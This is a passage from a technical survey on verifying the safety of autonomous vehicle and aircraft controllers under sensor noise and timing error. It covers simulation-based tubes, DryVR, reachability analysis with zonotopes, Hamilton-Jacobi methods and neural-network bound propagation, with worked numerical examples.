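2. Inflate each run into a tube that contains every run from the same ball, using β for the radius at each moment.
3. If the tube contains no unsafe state, remove the ball from the list.
4. If the simulation itself shows a violation, stop and report it as a counterexample.
5. If neither applies, replace the ball with smaller ones and repeat. When the list is empty, the system is safe.

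A general-purpose discrepancy function is |x − x′|·exp(Lt), where L is the largest possible difference in rate of change per unit difference in state. For the speed controller, gaps that differ by 1 m change at rates that differ by 0.5 m/s, so L is 0.5 per second.

Suppose the gap starts somewhere between 19 and 21 m, all later readings are perfect, and the gap must stay above 17 m for 4 s. The first simulation starts at 20 m and stays there. Its tube has a radius of 1 m at the start and exp(2) = 7.4 m after 4 s. The bottom of the tube is then at 12.6 m, so the tube doesn't show whether the gap always stays above 17 m.

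The algorithm splits the range in two and simulates from 19.5 and 20.5 m. Each tube now grows from 0.5 to 3.7 m, and both still dip below 17 m. Another split produces four tubes, each growing from 0.25 to 1.85 m. The lowest point on any of them is 18.05 m, so the requirement holds for every start in the range. The proof took seven simulations in total.

The bound scales badly with time. If the run lasts 10 s instead of 4, the radius grows by a factor of 148 and the final round needs 64 simulations. If four state variables each needed to be divided that finely, it would need 64⁴, or about 17 million. Yet nearby runs of this controller approach each other, which the bound misses because the constant L doesn't distinguish between runs that separate and runs that converge. The exact bound is |x − x′|·exp(−0.5t), which gives a tube that never gets wider than it was at the start, and a single simulation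 proves safety for any length of time.

C2E2, a verification tool from the same research group, therefore computes *local* discrepancy functions, each valid only in a small part of the state space around the current run. Computing these functions requires the system's equations.

The algorithm is sound if β is correct. It always stops if the system is robustly safe or robustly unsafe, so it can run forever only in borderline cases, much like the searches that Fränzle's theorem concerns. The simulations are another source of error, because computers solve differential equations approximately. For a strict proof, the simulator has to return guaranteed bounds on each state.

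### Learning the bound from simulations

Carmakers often have a detailed simulator of a vehicle but no manageable set of equations. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, present a tool for this situation. The user supplies the rules for switching between modes, and the tool DryVR treats the motion within each mode as a black box. It looks for a discrepancy function of the form |x − x′|·K·exp(γt). Taking logarithms turns the condition into

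ln(distance at time t / distance at the start) ≤ γt + ln K.

Every pair of simulated runs gives a set of points, with time on one axis and the logarithm on the other. DryVR finds the lowest straight line that lies above all the points, and the line's slope and height give γ and K. A negative γ means the runs converge.

The line may be too low for runs that DryVR never simulated. Fan and colleagues give a formula for how many independent random points are enough: with (1/p)·ln(1/q) points, the line fails on less than a fraction p of all points, with a probability of at least 1 − q. For 1% and 99% confidence, this is 461 points. They used only 10 to 20 runs per mode, and twenty runs contain only ten pairs that have no run in common, so a separate test supports the result better than the formula does. Fan and colleagues tested the learned functions on 1,000 new runs per mode. The functions were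 correct for 96% of the points with more than 10 training runs, and for over 99.9% with more than 20.

That is strong evidence but not a proof, because DryVR's soundness theorem assumes every learned function is correct. A missed collision would also most likely come from rare behaviour, such as a wheel that locks only from certain starting speeds.

The driving tests ran on a laptop. A manoeuvre counted as unsafe if two vehicles came within 2 units of each other both along and across the road.

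| Manoeuvre | Starting positions along the road | Result | Splits | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A overtakes B | A: −1 to 1; B: 14 to 16 | Safe | 4 | 208 s |
| A overtakes B | A: −1 to 1; B: 4 to 6.5 | Unsafe | 5 | 153 s |
| A overtakes B behind a third car, C | A: −3 to 3; B: 14 to 23; C: 36 to 45 | Safe | 4 | 198 s |
| A overtakes B behind a third car, C | A: −3 to 3; B: 14 to 15; C: 16 to 20 | Unsafe | None | 21 s |

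DryVR also tries random runs before it builds any tubes, and it stops at once if one of them fails.

The *Road to safe autonomy* study applied DryVR to emergency braking. Cars drive in one lane at the same speed, the first one brakes, and each follower brakes after a reaction time. A gap below 2 m counts as a collision. At 22 m/s (79 km/h), with equal braking and reaction times between 1.8 and 1.9 s, DryVR proved two cars safe if they start more than 44 m apart. A hand calculation gives nearly the same result. The rear car covers up to 22 × 1.9 = 41.8 m before it brakes, and adding the 2 m limit gives 43.8 m.

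With three cars, the tool needed 47 m between the first two and 49 m between the last two. Fan and colleagues conclude that safe distances grow with the number of cars. But each car brakes in a fixed way, so the third car can't affect the gap between the first two. The extra 3 m in that gap probably comes from looser tubes.

Each scenario took 3 to 5 s, fast enough to map a range of conditions. For two cars at 30 m/s, with the rear car braking harder, Fan and colleagues divided starting gaps of 40 to 50 m and reaction times of 0.7 to 2.4 s into 170 boxes. DryVR either proved a box safe or calculated an upper limit on the collision speed. In the worst box, with the shortest gaps and the slowest reactions, the limit was 17.5 m/s. Weighting each limit by the probability of its box gave an average of 2.86 m/s. This calculation assumes that drivers' gaps and reaction times are independent, which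 is doubtful if inattentive drivers also follow more closely.

These results cover sensor error only at the start. A gap reading of 46 m that may be off by 1 m corresponds to starting gaps between 45 and 47 m, which are safe for two cars at 22 m/s. The cars then brake along a fixed profile and no longer react to the measured gap. If a controller keeps reading its sensors, the bound needs a second term that adds up the effects of errors during the run. For the speed controller, errors of up to 1 m alter the gap's rate of change by at most 0.5 m/s, so simply adding up their effects gives a bound of 5 m on the deviation after 10 s. The true limit is 1 m, because the effects of earlier errors fade.

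### Runs that converge

A bound on continuous sensor error stays useful over long periods if it accounts for this fading. A system is *contracting* if, for some positive rate c, the distance between any two of its runs after time t is at most exp(−ct) times the starting distance. If an error pushes two runs apart at a speed of at most d, the distance between them never exceeds d/c plus what remains of the starting distance. For the speed controller, d is 0.5 m/s and c is 0.5 per second, so d/c is 1 m. One simulation with perfect sensors therefore represents every run with bounded noise, for any length of time.

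For the acceleration controller the gap alone is the wrong distance to use. Two runs that start with the same gap but a speed difference of 1 m/s first drift apart, by up to 3.8 m. The quantity

V = (difference in gap)² + 25 × (difference in speed)²

never increases, however. It starts at 25, so the gaps can never differ by more than the square root of 25, or 5 m. This is somewhat more than the true 3.8 m, but it requires no simulation of the second run.

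Fainekos and Pappas, in *MTL Robust Testing and Verification for LPV Systems*, use functions of this kind, called *bisimulation functions*, for linear systems with uncertain parameters. In a car, one such parameter could be the mass, which depends on the load. The function must be at least as large as the squared difference between the outputs, and it must not increase for any permitted parameter values. An engineer can then check the system with one fixed set of parameter values against a stricter requirement. If it passes, the system meets the original requirement for all other permitted values. Their main example is an electrical transmission line with uncertain capacitance, modelled with ten state variables.

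Under continuous sensor noise, the function that measures the distance between two runs has to shrink over time. If it only stays constant, each new error can add to the previous ones. Many driving situations have no such function. A small difference can make a car overtake in one run and stay in its lane in another, and the two runs then separate however well the controller tracks its path.

### Errors in timing

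The tube theorem compares two signals at the same moment, so it handles delay poorly. At motorway speed, even a short delay counts as a large position error. *Temporal robustness* instead measures how far a signal can shift in time before the verdict changes.

Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications*, define two versions of temporal robustness. The *synchronous* value is the longest time the whole signal can shift without changing the verdict. The *asynchronous* value allows a different shift for each comparison in the formula. To calculate the asynchronous value, a program measures how long each comparison keeps its current truth value and combines these times with the same minimum and maximum rules as before. Both versions have separate values for left shifts, which make events happen earlier, and right shifts, which make them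 happen later.

Suppose car A occupies a junction from 3 to 5 s and car B from 7 to 9 s, and the two must never be there together. If both cars are late by the same amount, they still never meet, so the synchronous value is infinite. If only B arrives early, they meet after a shift of 2 s, which is the asynchronous value to the left. They also meet if only A is late by 2 s.

The asynchronous value applies when each sensor or car has its own delay. Rodionova and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the synchronous value in magnitude. They also use both values to design controllers that tolerate as much delay as possible. The synchronous version takes less computation.

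If A is late and B is early, a shift of 1 s each is enough to cause a collision, but neither one-directional value covers this case. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) introduces a value that accounts for shifts in both directions.

Real sensor data have both position errors and delays. *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (Schön and Lindemann, 2026) considers pairs of bounds, one on position error and one on time shift. A pair is admissible if the signal satisfies the formula for every position error within the first bound combined with every set of time shifts, earlier or later, within the second. The paper defines *spatiotemporal robustness* as the set of admissible pairs in which neither bound can increase without the other decreasing.

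The car with a smallest gap of 7.2 m and a required gap of 5 m shows why one number for each kind of error isn't enough. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s when the gap is smallest. A position error of up to ε metres for each car can reduce the gap by up to 2ε metres. If the two cars' timing also shifts by up to τ seconds in opposite directions, the gap can shrink by up to another 60τ metres. The requirement holds as long as 2ε + 60τ is no more than 2.2 m.

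| Position error per car | Admissible time shift per car |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 37 ms |
| 0.5 m | 20 ms |
| 1 m | 3 ms |
| 1.1 m | 0 ms |

The margin is 1.1 m for position error alone and 37 ms for timing error alone, but errors of both sizes together would reduce the gap by 4.4 m. The verdict for a 1 m position error therefore holds only if the data are almost perfectly synchronised, but a single lidar scan can take 100 ms.

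The exact set of pairs is usually too hard to compute. Schön and Lindemann calculate the set for each comparison and combine the sets with minimum and maximum rules. They prove that the result never overstates the true robustness. The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of coordinates that can shift independently. If each can shift by up to 50 time steps in either direction, three coordinates allow 101³, or about a million, combinations.

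In a test on a simulated F-16 flight, the method took 53, 3 and 14 s to analyse three requirements. The requirement to climb in time left the least room for position errors at shifts below 30 time steps, while the requirement to clear a danger zone by a deadline left the least at longer shifts. A single robustness value calculated at zero shift would have reflected only the climb requirement.

In their driving example, taken from the Waymo Open Dataset, a vehicle passes a crossing moments before a pedestrian steps into the road. The vehicle had to stay at least 1 m from the pedestrian over 91 time steps. The admissible position error fell almost linearly as the time shift grew. The analysis took 0.67 s.

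Schön and Lindemann leave the system's dynamics to future work, so the result applies only to the recorded paths. In a real encounter, detecting the pedestrian late could also make the vehicle brake later and follow a different path.

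## Computing every state the car can reach

Reachability analysis needs no simulated run, unlike the previous section's method, which extended one run to the runs near it. A program starts with the set of all states the car could be in now and computes the set of all states it could be in one step later, for every permitted sensor error. It repeats this until the end of the manoeuvre. Each new set includes the states the car could reach when the controller acts on wrong readings, so the result applies to the closed loop.

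### One dimension

Suppose a car steers to stay in the middle of its lane, and x is its distance from the centre line in metres. At each step the controller measures x with an error n and steers back by a fraction K of the measured value. Wind and bumps move the car by a further w. Then

x next = x − K(x + n) + w.

Let the sensor error n be at most 0.5 m in either direction, the disturbance w at most 0.05 m, and K = 0.2. The right-hand side is then 0.8x − 0.2n + w. If x can be anywhere between −r and r, the radius r of the reachable set follows

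r next = 0.8r + 0.15.

A car that starts on the centre line can be up to 0.15 m away from it after one step, 0.50 m after five and 0.67 m after ten. This maximum distance approaches 0.75 m but never exceeds it, because 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.75. Control engineers call the set of positions within 0.75 m of the centre line *invariant*, because no permitted error can take the car out of it. A car 1.8 m wide has 0.85 m of room on each side when centred in a 3.5 m lane, so it always stays in its lane, with at least 0.10 m to spare.

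For any gain K up to 1, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.5 + 0.05/K metres. The sensor contributes 0.5 m whatever the gain is, because a constant error moves the line the car follows. The disturbance contributes 0.05/K, which shrinks as the controller steers harder. Above K = 1, the car overshoots at every step and the limit rises again.

| Gain K | Largest possible deviation in the long run | Standard deviation if all errors are random |
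|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 m | 0.09 m |
| 0.2 | 0.75 m | 0.11 m |
| 0.5 | 0.60 m | 0.17 m |
| 1.0 | 0.55 m | 0.29 m |
| 1.5 | 1.60 m | 0.50 m |

The last column assumes independent errors, uniformly distributed within the same bounds. An engineer who tuned the controller against random noise would choose a gain of about 0.1, because gentle steering averages the readings. With that gain, the worst sequence of errors takes the car out of its lane.

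### Several dimensions

A vehicle model has several state variables that influence each other, so the program needs a shape that can represent their connections. Many tools use *zonotopes*. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + α_p g_p, with every α between −1 and 1.

The vector c is the centre, and the vectors g are the *generators*. In a plane, two generators usually give a parallelogram and three a hexagon.

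One step of a linear model multiplies the state by a matrix A and adds noise. To multiply a zonotope by A, the program multiplies the centre and each generator by A. To add two zonotopes, it adds their centres and joins their lists of generators. Both operations are exact and need little computation.

Suppose a car's sideways position is uncertain by 0.5 m and its sideways speed by 0.1 m/s. The generators are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.1). If the car doesn't steer for one second, its speed adds to its position, and the generators become (0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1). The second generator links the two variables because a car that drifts left faster ends up further left. If gusts can change the speed by 0.05 m/s, the program adds a third generator, (0, 0.05). The position is now uncertain by 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.6 m.

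A box with sides parallel to the axes can't represent that link. If a program replaces the set with a box after every step, it adds corners that no real run reaches. The next step moves those corners too, and the next box has to contain them. This growth is called the *wrapping effect*. Suppose the set starts as a square box and each step turns it by 45°. The box around a square turned by 45° is √2 times as wide as the square, so after eight steps the box is 16 times as wide as at the start, although the true set has returned to its original position.

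Control loops that oscillate rotate their reachable sets in much the same way. One example is the earlier car-following controller that sets the acceleration and overshoots its target gap. If we enclosed its reachable set in a box at every short step, the computed range of gaps would eventually double about every four seconds, even though the real runs converge.

Zonotopes rotate with the set, but each step adds generators, so their number would grow without limit. Althoff and Dolan explain in *Set-Based Computation of Vehicle Behaviors for the Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* that programs therefore have to simplify the zonotopes, which brings back some of the wrapping effect.

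Real vehicle equations also contain sines, cosines and divisions by speed. Althoff and Dolan approximate them by linear equations around a simulated path and treat the approximation error as an extra bounded disturbance. The bound on this error and the size of the reachable set depend on each other, so the program guesses a bound, computes the set and checks that the true error is within the guess. If it isn't, the program rejects the plan as unsafe, so a bad guess can make it reject a safe plan but can't make it approve an unsafe one. The program also encloses the motion between time steps, so it can't miss a brief violation there.

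### Verifying plans while the car drives

Nobody can verify every traffic situation in advance, so *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan) presents a method that verifies each plan during the drive. Every plan ends with the car stopping in a safe place. The car switches to a new plan only after the program has proved it safe. Otherwise it keeps following the previous plan, which has already passed, and if no new plan passes, it makes the stop at the end of that plan.

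Sensor noise enters through the tracking controller, which steers the car back to its planned path. In the tests, the car's measured position could be off by up to 6 cm along each axis, its heading by up to 0.15° and its speed by up to 0.06 m/s. Althoff and Dolan set the position and heading bounds at three standard deviations, based on the manufacturer's specification, which covers 99.7% of readings if the errors are Gaussian. Their earlier simulation used four standard deviations, which gave a position bound of 8 cm and covered 99.994% of readings. The errors may vary over time in any way within these bounds, so the reachable set also covers errors that switch in time with the car's oscillations.

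These bounds apply only to the car's measurements of its own motion. For every other vehicle, the program starts from a range of possible positions and speeds. In the tests, the range was ±5 m along the road, ±1 m across it and ±1 m/s, which is wider than most of the errors measured for cars in clear view.

The program then predicts everywhere the other vehicles could go. It assumes that they:

- accelerate, brake and turn with at most 7 m/s² in total, and less when engine power limits them
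- stop accelerating at 20% above the speed limit
- don't reverse
- don't leave the road or enter a lane for oncoming traffic

If the sensors detect that a vehicle has broken one of the traffic rules, the program drops that rule for that vehicle. This can only enlarge the predicted area, so the method stays sound.

The acceleration limit of 7 m/s² alone keeps a vehicle within ½ × 7 × t² metres of where it would be after t seconds at constant velocity, which is 3.5 m after one second and 14 m after two. The program narrows this area by intersecting it with bounds from other simplified models. In one, vehicles move only along their lane, so full acceleration gives the foremost position and full braking the rearmost. Each simplified model allows every movement the original model allows, so the intersection still contains every possible position. A plan is safe if the car's area never overlaps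 with the other vehicles' areas and never leaves the road.

Althoff and Dolan tested the method on a Cadillac SRX that Carnegie Mellon University had converted for automated driving. On a former steel production site in Pittsburgh, the car changed lanes to pass an obstacle and then changed back, at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h). It did this 14 times on a surface with potholes and loose tarmac and 13 times on a better one. The obstacle and the other vehicles were virtual, so a failure couldn't cause a real crash.

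When the oncoming vehicle started 110 to 120 m along the road, the program proved that the car could pass the obstacle. When the vehicle started at 85 to 95 m, the program could not prove this, so the car would have kept to its earlier plan and stopped behind the obstacle. In a third case, the oncoming vehicle left its lane after 5.9 s. The program then stopped assuming that the vehicle would stay in its lane, and proved that the car could stop before the vehicle could reach it.

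Computing the car's reachable set for a 7.5 s manoeuvre took 4.2 s on a laptop, so the car travels 31.5 m before it can begin a new plan. Computing the reachable sets of the other vehicles took a few hundredths of a second. Althoff and Dolan estimate that if a child steps into the road, the program must finish within about 0.1 s, which is 42 times faster. They proposed storing verified results for a few typical evasive manoeuvres. In their earlier simulation of such a manoeuvre, a swerve around a pedestrian, 5 s of driving took 2.24 s to compute.

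The tests show that the calculation can keep up with planned manoeuvres at low speed, but they are weaker evidence that the disturbance bounds are right. The car drove at constant speed because the engineers couldn't yet command its acceleration, and Althoff and Dolan left validating the bounds in extensive test drives to future work. They also assume that the sensors detect every relevant road user. Even then, the method guarantees only that the car doesn't cause a crash, since a car in a traffic jam can't avoid being hit from behind.

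Putting a fixed margin around the planned path takes less computation. Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues do this in *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Nonlinear Autonomous Vehicle Models*, using a theorem that bounds the tracking error if some measure of that error always shrinks. The remaining problem is simple enough for UPPAAL, a program that checks timed automata. They used it to find faults in an existing collision-avoidance algorithm and to prove that an improved version was free of them. Althoff and Dolan object that a fixed margin has to suit every manoeuvre. A car can stray more than a metre from its path in an emergency swerve, but with a margin that large it couldn't drive slowly through a narrow gap between parked cars.

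Later systems keep the idea of a verified fallback. *SanDRA* computes a fail-safe plan alongside its language model's decisions, and the plan ends in a state that stays safe indefinitely. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) describes the more exact kind of reachability analysis as still too slow for real-time use in complex environments. It proposes speeding up the approximate kind with a neural network that performs the set operations. Such a method is sound only if the network's errors are also bounded.

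### Matching the model to the car

A small error in the vehicle model can invalidate a proof. Suppose an engineer records a step in which a bump moves the lane-keeping car by 8 cm, when the model assumes at most 5 cm. With K = 0.2, the limit rises from 0.75 m to 0.90 m. This exceeds the 0.85 m that the lane leaves, so the proof no longer holds.

A model is *reachset-conformant* if its reachable set contains every output the real system can produce, at every step of every permitted test. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this condition is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety results from the model to the real system. But conformance checking can confirm the condition only for recorded runs.

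Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, automate fitting the bounds. Their program, ConfID, takes an ordinary vehicle or robot model and adds bounded uncertainty to its starting state, inputs and equations. It then uses linear programming to find uncertainty sets that cover every recorded run while keeping the reachable sets small. They also bound the probability that a new run falls outside the model, without assuming a particular distribution. This bound holds only if the new run comes from the same mix of conditions as the recorded ones, so it doesn't apply to driving on ice if no runs were recorded on ice. In experiments on two simulated systems and an industrial robot, the models covered new behaviour more reliably than the alternatives, with sets of similar or smaller size.

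Covering each moment separately isn't enough for some requirements. Suppose a model assumes a sensor has a constant offset of either +1 m or −1 m, while the real offset switches between the two. At every moment, the model's set contains the real offset, but no run of the model contains a switch. This kind of switching made a 1 m error grow to more than 3 m in the acceleration controller. A proof that the gap always recovers within 4 s could therefore hold for the model but not for the car. ConfID can also enforce *trace conformance*, which requires the model to reproduce each recorded sequence as a whole.

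Testing a complete car in every version would take too many runs. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) proved in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* that engineers can fit a model to each component separately. If each model covers its component, the combined model covers the whole system, whether the components are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. For five components with four versions each, engineers would analyse 20 components instead of 1,024 complete systems.

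They demonstrated this on a test bench for car brakes. One of the models described a hydraulic unit from its inputs and outputs alone. When a part changes late in development, engineers can widen the uncertainty immediately and narrow it after new measurements.

### Working backwards from a failure

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* works backward from failures to compute which earlier states could lead to them. A function l(x) is positive in safe states and zero or negative in failed ones, such as collisions. The *value* V(x, t) is the smallest l that the system will reach between time t and the end of the analysis, starting from state x, under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance d.

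At the end, V equals l. One short time step Δt earlier,

V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and max_u min_d V(x + f(x, u, d)·Δt, t + Δt),

where u is the command and f is the rate of change of the state. A computer stores V on a grid of states and applies this rule repeatedly, back to the present. From any state with a positive V, the controller can avoid failure. As the time step shrinks, the rule turns into the partial differential equation that gives the method its name.

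The rule picks the best command for the true state x, which a controller with noisy sensors doesn't have. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid this problem by fixing the controller k in advance. An adversary then chooses the estimation error e as well as the disturbance:

V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and min_{d,e} V(x + f(x, k(x + e), d)·Δt, t + Δt).

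The controller is already fixed, so existing programs can compute V. Finding the best possible controller for noisy estimates is harder, and the paper leaves it to future work.

For example, if the lane-keeping car has a gain of 0.1, the adversary can push it out of its lane in one step when it starts at least 0.833 m from the centre line, and within two steps when it starts at least 0.815 m away. Within 19 steps, the adversary can do this even when the car starts on the centre line.

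Lin and colleagues analysed an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A neural network estimates its sideways position and heading from wing-camera images, and the controller steers by a weighted sum of the two estimates. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 m from the centre line. The researchers measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator and chose bounds that covered a given share of those errors. Computing V for 20 s of taxiing took at most 2 s on a grid of about a million states.

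Starting from the centre line, the aircraft was safe for error bounds covering up to 99.68% of the observed errors. The guarantee does not cover the other 0.32%, or show how often such errors would occur in an hour of driving or taxiing. When the bounds were widened to cover 99.7%, the original controller failed, but the aircraft remained safe with other controller gains.

The analysis also showed how controllers fail. If the gain on sideways position is too high, the aircraft over-corrects when the network's position estimate is wrong. If the gain on heading is too high, the aircraft can drift off course while it appears aligned with the centre line. Even with the original gains, a constant 1° error in the heading estimate shifts the aircraft's eventual path sideways by about 0.6 m.

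Their other case is a lunar rover that drives at 1 m/s and navigates by camera. When its headlights are off, the bound on its position error grows by 0.1 m every second along each axis. Lin and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each state on the grid. These missed many unsafe states that the backward calculation had found. The estimates had settled after a tenth of the runs, so more would hardly have helped. The backward calculation also produced specific sequences of errors that lead to a collision.

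They then used V to calculate how long the rover can safely drive in the dark before turning on its lights. A similar calculation could determine how long a car can safely go without detecting a vehicle ahead.

For a rover steered by a neural network, they compared their method with NNV, a verification tool that propagates sets from step to step. Both methods assumed the same limits on sensor error, 0.5 m in position and 0.1 rad in heading. NNV's sets of potentially unsafe states were 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of 0.5 s and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 s.

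NNV put a box around the set at every step, and Lin and colleagues attribute the growing difference to the resulting wrapping effect. Without the boxes, NNV's set for 1 s was 2.0 times as large instead of 2.4 times, but the number of pieces grew so fast that NNV couldn't compute much further ahead. The comparison slightly favors the grid method, because that method computes V only approximately and a strict proof would also have to bound the numerical error.

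Neither case is a road car, and the size of the grid is the main obstacle to analysing one. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points and four need 100 million. Bounding the controller's commands over the rover's four-dimensional grid took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor. The Cadillac model has seven state variables and would need 100 trillion points. Zonotopes can handle seven variables on a laptop, but they produce looser sets.

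### Planning with the same sets

In *model predictive control*, a computer plans a short sequence of commands, carries out the first one and then plans again. *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* uses zonotopes to leave room for sensor error in these plans. It splits the true state into three parts:

true state = planned state + (estimate − planned state) + (true state − estimate).

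If the program can bound both differences, it shrinks the permitted region by those bounds and keeps the planned state inside the smaller region. The true state then stays inside the original region.

The estimation error e, which is the last of the three parts, follows

e next = (A − LC)e − Lv + w,

where v is the sensor noise, w is the disturbance, and C describes which parts of the state the sensors measure. The gain L determines how strongly each measurement corrects the estimate. This has the same form as the lane-keeping equation, and the zonotope rules apply directly. The program looks for a gain L with which the error set, after one step, fits inside a smaller copy of itself. The set is then invariant, so the car doesn't have to recompute it while driving. A similar calculation bounds the difference between the estimate and the plan.

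In the experiment, a small robot drove in a 2 m by 2 m area under an overhead camera. The noise bounds were 4.9 and 6.7 cm in the two directions, around a small offset. The design allowed 10 cm for estimation error and 20 cm for deviation from the plan, so the planned path had to stay 30 cm inside the boundary on each side, more than four times the larger noise bound. In a tight space, such margins could leave no permitted plan.

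The total penalty, which combined the robot's distance from its target and its control effort, was 9,020, compared with 12,320 for a design for Gaussian noise. The experiment made only this one comparison, with one choice of settings for the Gaussian design. The noise set covered only 95% of the measured camera errors, and the experiment assumed an exact heading and no disturbances.

That method needs a linear model and computes its sets before the drive. In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute sets during the drive for planners that try many possible command sequences. They use intervals, which are fast but prone to wrapping. Their method reduced safety violations by over 99% in a racing simulation, and a model racing car using it drove without crashing.

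A real planner may also run out of time before it finds the best plan. In *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026) therefore include the planner's own calculation in the reachable set. Their planner improves its commands by gradient descent, a series of small corrections, and they treat each correction as another step of the system. They represent the sets with *Taylor models*, which are polynomials with an interval that bounds the remaining error. The formulas become very large. For a cart that balances a pole, a single derivative has more than 31,000 terms in its numerator. They also tested the method on a drone moving in a vertical plane. Both controllers received exact readings of the state.

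## Neural-network controllers with noisy inputs

The lane-keeping controller with a gain of 0.2 turns a 0.5 m sensor error into 0.1 m of unwanted steering, wherever the car is in its lane. A neural network has no such fixed gain. It passes its inputs through layers of *neurons*, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a non-linear function. The most common is ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The controllers in this section receive a short list of numbers, such as distances and speeds, and return a command.

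### How small errors grow

Every layer can amplify an error. If each of three layers triples the differences it receives, an input error of 0.1 changes the output by 2.7. Ordinary training does little to prevent this because it rewards good outputs on the training examples but doesn't limit how steeply the output can change between them.

Researchers first noticed *adversarial examples* in image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture made networks misclassify it. They later found them in networks for speech, language and control. Manganaris and colleagues list them as a well-known weakness of learned robot policies. Finding one usually takes a deliberate search, but they matter for ordinary sensors too, because a noise bound of ε permits every error up to that size, including the most harmful one.

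Much of the research uses ACAS Xu, a system that gives drones turning instructions to avoid other aircraft. The instructions come from a very large lookup table, and engineers proposed an array of 45 neural networks as a compact replacement. *DeepSafe* (2017) grouped known inputs to one of these networks into regions with the same correct instruction. It then used the solver Reluplex to search each region for inputs that made the network give a different instruction, and found some in six regions. ACAS Xu experts confirmed that some were genuine, but considered them border cases of little importance.

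### Bounding the output

*Bound propagation* takes a range of inputs and computes a range that contains every possible output. For example, a tiny network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where x lies between −1 and 1, outputs the absolute value of x, so its true output range is 0 to 1.

Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons separately. Each outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This upper bound is sound but twice the true maximum, because x would have to be 1 and −1 at once to reach it.

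*Linear relaxation* keeps track of x. If z lies between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

This gives (x + 1)/2 for one neuron and (1 − x)/2 for the other. The x cancels in the sum and leaves 1, which is exact.

For the lower bound, the line αz never exceeds ReLU(z) for any α between 0 and 1, but the slope α affects how tight the bound is. With α = 1 for one neuron and 0 for the other, the lower bound on the sum is x, which can be as low as −1. With equal slopes, the lower bound is 0, which is again exact.

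*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verifier α,β-CROWN applies this to large networks. The verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with its bounding lines, until only a linear formula in the inputs remains. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, the basic step in training. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier can adjust the slopes of the lines.

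### Splitting the problem

Linear relaxation isn't always exact. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for x between −1 and 1, and its output must stay below 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1, and linear relaxation gives 0.75 even with the best slopes, so neither proves that the output stays below 0.6.

*Branch and bound* splits the range and tries again on each part, and here one split is enough for the proof. When x is between −1 and 0, both neurons return zero. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is x, and linear relaxation gives exactly 0.5.

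A solver can also split the problem into cases by fixing which neurons are on and which are off. In each case the network is linear and easy to check, but 20 undecided neurons allow about a million combinations. Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced in 2017, and its successor Marabou search these combinations and use linear programming to rule out many at once. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so the worst cases probably take exponential time with any method.

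Solvers like these are *complete*, meaning that with enough time they either prove the property or find an input that violates it. A user of Marabou describes the bad outputs, and the solver returns "UNSAT" if no permitted input produces them, or "SAT" with an input that does. α,β-CROWN first searches for a violation, then tries a single pass of bound propagation, and splits the problem into pieces only if both fail. It can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown", which is not evidence for or against the property.

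Splitting the inputs works best when there are few of them. Halving the range of every input makes 32 pieces for five inputs and more than two billion billion for 61. α,β-CROWN therefore usually splits only the input whose range has the largest effect on the bound.

### One decision and the whole drive

The tests so far check whether sensor error changes a network's output for one set of readings. A controller that ignores its sensors and never brakes would pass them all, since no error changes its output, and it would still crash. The tests would also fail a controller for switching between two equally safe commands, which puts no one at risk. Whether the ACAS Xu experts were right about their border cases therefore depends on where the aircraft fly afterwards.

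Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop by working backwards from collisions. They found encounters in which the networks steer the aircraft into a collision even when its sensors are perfect, it follows every instruction instantly, and the intruder flies straight. More accurate sensors therefore could not prevent these collisions. An earlier study, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), obtained the first sound guarantees for the whole ACAS Xu loop, but only for some of the starting states.

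To cover the closed loop with noisy readings, a program can combine network bounds with the vehicle model:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible true state.
2. Enlarge the set by ε to get every possible reading.
3. Bound the network's output over those readings.
4. Put the states and commands into the vehicle model to get the next set of states, and repeat.

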